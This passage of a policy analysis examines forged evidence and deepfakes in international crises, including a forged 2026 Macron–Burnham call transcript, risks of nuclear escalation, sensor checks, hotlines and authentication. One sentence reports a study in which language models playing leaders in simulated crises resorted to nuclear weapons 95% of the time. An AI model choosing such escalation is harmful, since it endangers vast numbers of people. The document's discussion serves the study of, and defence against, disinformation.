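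A Chinese commander would expect a genuine order to travel over a military network and would look for ships and aircraft carrying it out. China is not known to have responded to the forged audio of Marcos. Philippine officials could check whether he had given the order, so they did not need to analyse the voice.

### The Macron–Burnham transcript

In early December 2026 Russia's government treated an anonymous blog post as evidence that Britain and France were planning to prolong the war in Ukraine. The post was a supposed transcript of a call on 16 October between President Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In it, Macron says that Ukraine must keep fighting "until at least 2029", and Burnham says that Russia must lose Crimea and Kaliningrad, its Baltic territory between Poland and Lithuania.

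The earliest known copy of the fake transcript was an unsigned English text posted on 30 November on Telegraph, a publishing site run by the messaging company Telegram, according to h.ua's *Фейкова «стенограма» Макрона й Бернема спричинила дипломатичну ескалацію Росії* (2026). The South African website CAJ News Africa also ran the story before most Russians had heard of it. On 1 December a user called Well-wisher81 posted the text on the blogging platform Medium, in Japanese with an English translation. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, found no explanation for the choice of Japanese. Meduza's *Blogging platform Medium suspends account that posted a 'transcript'* (2026) reports that the account had no other posts and has since been suspended.

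The story then spread within minutes, according to a timeline in *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript* (Lisova, 2026), which draws on work by the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo. Pro-war Telegram channels began posting the text at 9:14 pm Moscow time on 2 December. By 9:27 pm, both main state news agencies, TASS and RIA Novosti, had reported it, and Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, had commented. Nobody could have checked a two-page Japanese document properly in 13 minutes.

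Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, raised the possibility of a nuclear strike while conceding that the transcript of a supposed Macron–Burnham call might be fake. On 3 December the defence ministry alleged that London and Paris were behind a plan to cut off Kaliningrad by the start of 2027, and warned that it could use "all available forces and means". *Kremlin Pushes Fake Macron–Burnham Call* (Teige, 2026) notes that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov spoke of a leaked recording although nobody had released any audio. Lavrov said he had every reason to think the transcript was authentic, but offered no evidence (*Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript*, AFP report in The New Indian Express, 2026). His ministry summoned the British and French ambassadors.

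The British and French governments denied the call at once. British officials told the Financial Times that the two leaders had not spoken on 16 October, and the French presidency called the document a "crude forgery". On 4 December, Downing Street (2026) published a joint statement with the French presidency in which the two governments "vehemently" denied the call and condemned Russia's "irresponsible nuclear threats". Al-Monitor's *UK top diplomat slams 'desperate' Russia tactics over Burnham-Macron call 'nonsense'* (2026) reports that France also said it would summon Russia's chargé d'affaires. According to Xinhua's *Paris et Londres démentent l'existence d'un prétendu appel téléphonique* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that he did not believe the denials and that negotiating with the two leaders would be very difficult.

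The denials alone are weak evidence, because the two governments would probably have denied a genuine call too. A spokeswoman said that Downing Street publishes summaries of the prime minister's calls with world leaders, but this adds little, since it would hardly publish a secret plan. The lack of audio, the anonymous source and the errors in the text are better reasons to reject the transcript. The English includes "We must make ensure", an odd phrase for a British prime minister or his interpreter.

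No published forensic study has established how the forger made it. The most detailed opinion comes from Takashi Hirano, a Japanese journalist in Kyiv, whose analysis appears in InternetUA's *Очевидний фейк* (2026). He thinks a person with poor Japanese translated it from Russian, without AI:

- Burnham's first name appears as "Enji", which fits the Russian spelling of Andy but not the usual Japanese one.
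- One word lacks a character that learners of Japanese often leave out.
- The numerals switch between two widths within a line.

Hirano has edited the Japanese service of Ukraine's state news agency, so he is not neutral, but any reader of Japanese can check these errors. They are only in the Japanese text. A forger could still have used AI to draft the Russian or English, so it remains unknown whether AI was used.

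Sources close to the Kremlin's domestic policy team told Meduza that the Social Design Agency, a consultancy working for the presidential administration, fabricated the transcript (*France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call*, 2026). One theory is that Moscow wanted a reason to exclude Europe from its talks with the United States and Ukraine. The sources are anonymous, but the quick official reaction fits their account. If they are right, the Russian officials who quoted the transcript may not have been deceived by it.

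So far, the forgery's effects have mostly been statements by officials. Nikolai Patrushev, a longtime adviser to President Putin, had already accused the West in 2024 of planning to isolate Kaliningrad. Lithuania's president announced extra troops for the Kaliningrad border on 1 December, the day before the story spread widely in Russia. On 3 December the US envoy Steve Witkoff said he had met the British, French and German national security advisers to discuss ending the war, so the forgery had not shut Europe out of those discussions by then.

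### Which conditions mattered

The ratings below are judgements about how far each case met the four conditions.

| Case | Use of AI | Little time to check | Fitted existing fears | Trusted channel | Response hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinoviev letter, 1924 | None | Yes, with an election days away | Yes | Yes, SIS | Partly |
| Qatar, 2017 | None known | No | Yes | Yes, an official website | Partly; the blockade lasted over three years |
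| False Macron, 2022 | None reported | Yes | No alarming claim | Yes, a presidential call | Potentially |
| False Marcos, 2024 | Voice, according to Manila | Possibly | Yes | No, YouTube | Potentially |
| Macron–Burnham, 2026 | Unknown | No | Yes | No, an anonymous blog | Not so far |

None of the five cases clearly met all four conditions. Those conditions describe the danger to leaders who want to know the truth, but the cases of 2017 and 2026 suggest that a government may also find the false claim useful. Saudi Arabia and its partners had time to check the emir's quotes, and Russia had time to check the transcript after that first evening. A government that finds a forgery useful does not need it to be convincing, and may not change its behaviour when the item is proved fake.

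### The argument about nuclear war

In the worst case, a leader would order a nuclear attack because of synthetic evidence. No leader is publicly known to have come close. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) explains how it might happen in the United States. US and Russian forces can launch as soon as warning systems detect incoming missiles, which leaves minutes for a decision. During those minutes, US officials look for confirmation in satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and news. They then decide what to tell the president, who can order a launch without consulting anyone.

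Dumbacher describes two ways AI could mislead leaders. An AI system that interprets warning data could report an attack that is not happening. A deepfake in the public media could also lead a president to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of a strike, or a Chinese exercise for an attack on an ally. Politicians see such material on their own phones before any analyst has checked it.

Herb Lin makes a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Language models have made false content cheap to produce in bulk, and they require so little expertise that many more people can spread it. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Lin's three hypothetical scenarios, in which false content distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses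 the signals between nuclear states. The forger could also be a third party outside the crisis. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute considers a third party that uses AI to attack early-warning satellites and radars.

Real nuclear crises have involved false claims but, as far as is known, little AI. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his counterparts in several NATO countries to say that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to Drollette, the scholar Polina Sinovets argues that President Putin was preparing a justification for using a tactical nuclear weapon while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops were trying to withdraw across the Dnipro River. Drollette mentions deepfakes in this campaign, but the best-known misleading picture was a genuine, years-old photograph from Slovenia,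 which the Russian foreign ministry presented as Ukrainian radioactive material. At Ukraine's invitation, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites and found no sign of work on a dirty bomb.

The Lowy Institute notes that AI-made material circulated when India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought in May 2025. One altered video seemed to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets reported it. No public evidence links the video to a military decision.

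### Independent sensors and quick denials

A forged video cannot make a missile appear on radar. The US warning network draws on ground, airborne, maritime, space and cyber systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles. To fake an attack convincingly, a forger would have to deceive both at once.

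The precedents are mostly reassuring. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the US–Canadian air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. This was an accident, not a forgery, but it made artificial data look like a real attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported US launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

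An invented example shows both the value of sensors and the danger that remains. Suppose that in a tense hour the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 10,000. A convincing fake video appears, and officials consider such a video 100 times as likely if an attack is under way. The satellites would detect 99% of attacks. An alarm from them is 1,000 times as likely in an attack as at other times. Bayes' rule gives these results:

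| What officials have | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.01% |
| The fake video | 1% |
| The fake video, and no alarm from the satellites | 0.01% |
| A false satellite alarm, and no video | 9% |
| A false satellite alarm after the fake video | 91% |

If the satellites are working and detect no attack, they cancel the effect of the video. But a fake that circulates before an unrelated false alarm is dangerous because it makes officials more likely to believe the alarm. The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest if officials discount videos from the internet, as they should. Still, a forger can make a warning system's errors more dangerous without penetrating the system.

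Sensors also help less with smaller decisions. They can show that a warship is burning but not always who attacked it, and they cannot reveal what a president said in private.

Quick denials have contained most public fakes. In March 2022 a deepfake of President Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms, and he rejected it in his own video the same day. In June 2023 hacked Russian stations broadcast a fake address in which President Putin declared a general mobilisation, and the Kremlin promptly denied it. Even without AI, a fake can briefly fool a senior official in a nuclear state. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented Israeli threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power. Israel's defence ministry replied that the quoted statement was false, and the incident went no further.

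This record is biased towards failed forgeries, since it omits fakes that still fool people. Zelensky and Putin also had hours to issue denials, but a leader facing a missile warning would not have that long to respond. Traditional nuclear command systems allowed about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide on a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which warning systems detect later, could cut that to less than ten minutes.

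### What experiments have tested

No published wargame appears to have tested how people responsible for nuclear decisions respond to forged evidence. The closest is the NATO exercise of late 2025, in which planners reportedly ordered an attack after seeing a deepfake, but it had no comparison group.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame in which 580 players acted as the leaders of a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some received a way to attack the rival's. Teams worried about their own vulnerability did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty about a warning system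 leads directly to a launch. The finding may not apply to a good forgery, however, because the players knew they might have been hacked and a forgery's victim would not know they might have been deceived.

AI Frontiers also cites a King's College London study in which language models played leaders in simulated crises and resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The study did not test whether false evidence misleads human leaders.

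### The liar's dividend and a genuine telegram

The liar's dividend could also worsen a crisis. A government that has ordered an attack could call the intercepted order a deepfake, and its allies might believe it long enough to delay a response.

The best experimental evidence comes from domestic politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false. These denials raised support for the politician more than staying silent or apologising did. They worked against written reports but made little difference when the evidence was a video.

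That is a problem for intelligence, because most secret evidence reaches officials as text. The finding about video may also be out of date, because the paper appeared before convincing AI video became cheap. Müller and Choong's listening game suggests that people may now doubt genuine recordings more readily as well. However, American voters judging their own politicians are a poor guide to how officials would weigh a foreign intercept.

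People doubted genuine evidence long before AI. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted and read the telegram, and Britain gave it to the US government in February. American newspapers published it on 1 March.

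Many Americans called the Zimmermann Telegram a British forgery, and they had reasonable grounds. Britain wanted the United States in the war and, to protect its codebreakers, would not explain how it had got the text. The US government could check more than the public could. It obtained a copy of the coded message from the telegraph company Western Union, and an American diplomat in London decoded it with British help. The copy proved that Germany's embassy had sent that message, but the decoding still depended on a British codebook.

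On 3 March Zimmermann admitted that the telegram was his, which ended the public argument more effectively than any evidence Britain could have released. The United States declared war on 6 April, though German submarine attacks on its shipping had already brought the two countries close to war.

A government that admits to genuine leaks makes its later denials more believable, because people learn nothing from the denials of a government that denies everything. In March 2024, for example, Russian media published a recording of German air force officers discussing Taurus cruise missiles. The German defence ministry confirmed the interception, though it could not at first rule out alterations to the recording.

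### Hotlines, authentication and delay

Leaders can contact each other directly to check a suspicious item. The Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carried written messages because speech was easier to misunderstand. Each side supplied the encryption tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital. Neither government had to recognise a voice, so the design would still work against voice cloning.

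Dumbacher recommends better crisis channels and writes that Washington has no such line to Beijing. That claim is too strong, because the two governments agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defence line in 2008. The difficulty is getting China to answer, as in February 2023, when it declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

A secure line also confirms only who is speaking, not whether what they say is true. Shoigu himself telephoned about the dirty bomb. Physical inspection by an outside body helped in that case, but it took days.

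In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be useful if a deepfake of a military order circulated during a confrontation over Taiwan, but only if both governments counted the deepfake as an AI incident, and it is unclear whether they would. The officials who staff the channel would also need a direct route to military commanders and the ability to ask about an item before anyone had established whether AI made it.

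Governments can agree on authentication procedures before a crisis. Signed statements, call-backs through a switchboard and a named duty officer would let Polish officials confirm within minutes whether the French president was really on the line. But authentication shows who gave an order, not whether the order was justified. A US president uses secret codes to prove his identity before a nuclear launch, and the codes would still work if a forgery had misled him.

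Delay rules address that problem more directly. Dumbacher suggests that future presidents might have to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence staff a fixed period to validate the information behind the decision. Delay would usually do little harm, because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. Russia and China might reach the same conclusion about their submarines and mobile missiles. If missiles were already incoming, however, waiting would risk losing weapons in fixed silos, and military planners have long resisted accepting that risk. A rule would also be hard to enforce on a president determined to break it.

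SIPRI (2025) counted only just over half of the nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised to keep humans in control of launches. Human control protects against a machine that launches by mistake, but it does little against forgery, because a forger is trying to deceive the human. Dumbacher's more relevant advice is that agencies track the provenance of AI-derived information and tell policymakers when data is synthetic.

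Russian officials have called for international rules on deepfakes. Such rules could help where both sides want to avoid a false alarm, but somebody would have to decide what is fake. In December 2026, Russia rejected the word of both supposed participants in the call. A rule confined to deepfakes would also not have covered the planted quotes in Qatar or, if Hirano is right, the Macron–Burnham transcript. A broader rule already exists in a 1936 convention on broadcasting, whose members promised to stop broadcasts that harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, are incorrect. The Soviet Union joined it in 1983, and Britain and France withdrew during the same decade.

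*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes that democracies set up a formal process for weighing the risks before they use deepfakes themselves. A government known for forging its opponents' voices will find it harder to convince anyone in a crisis that a recording it has obtained is real.
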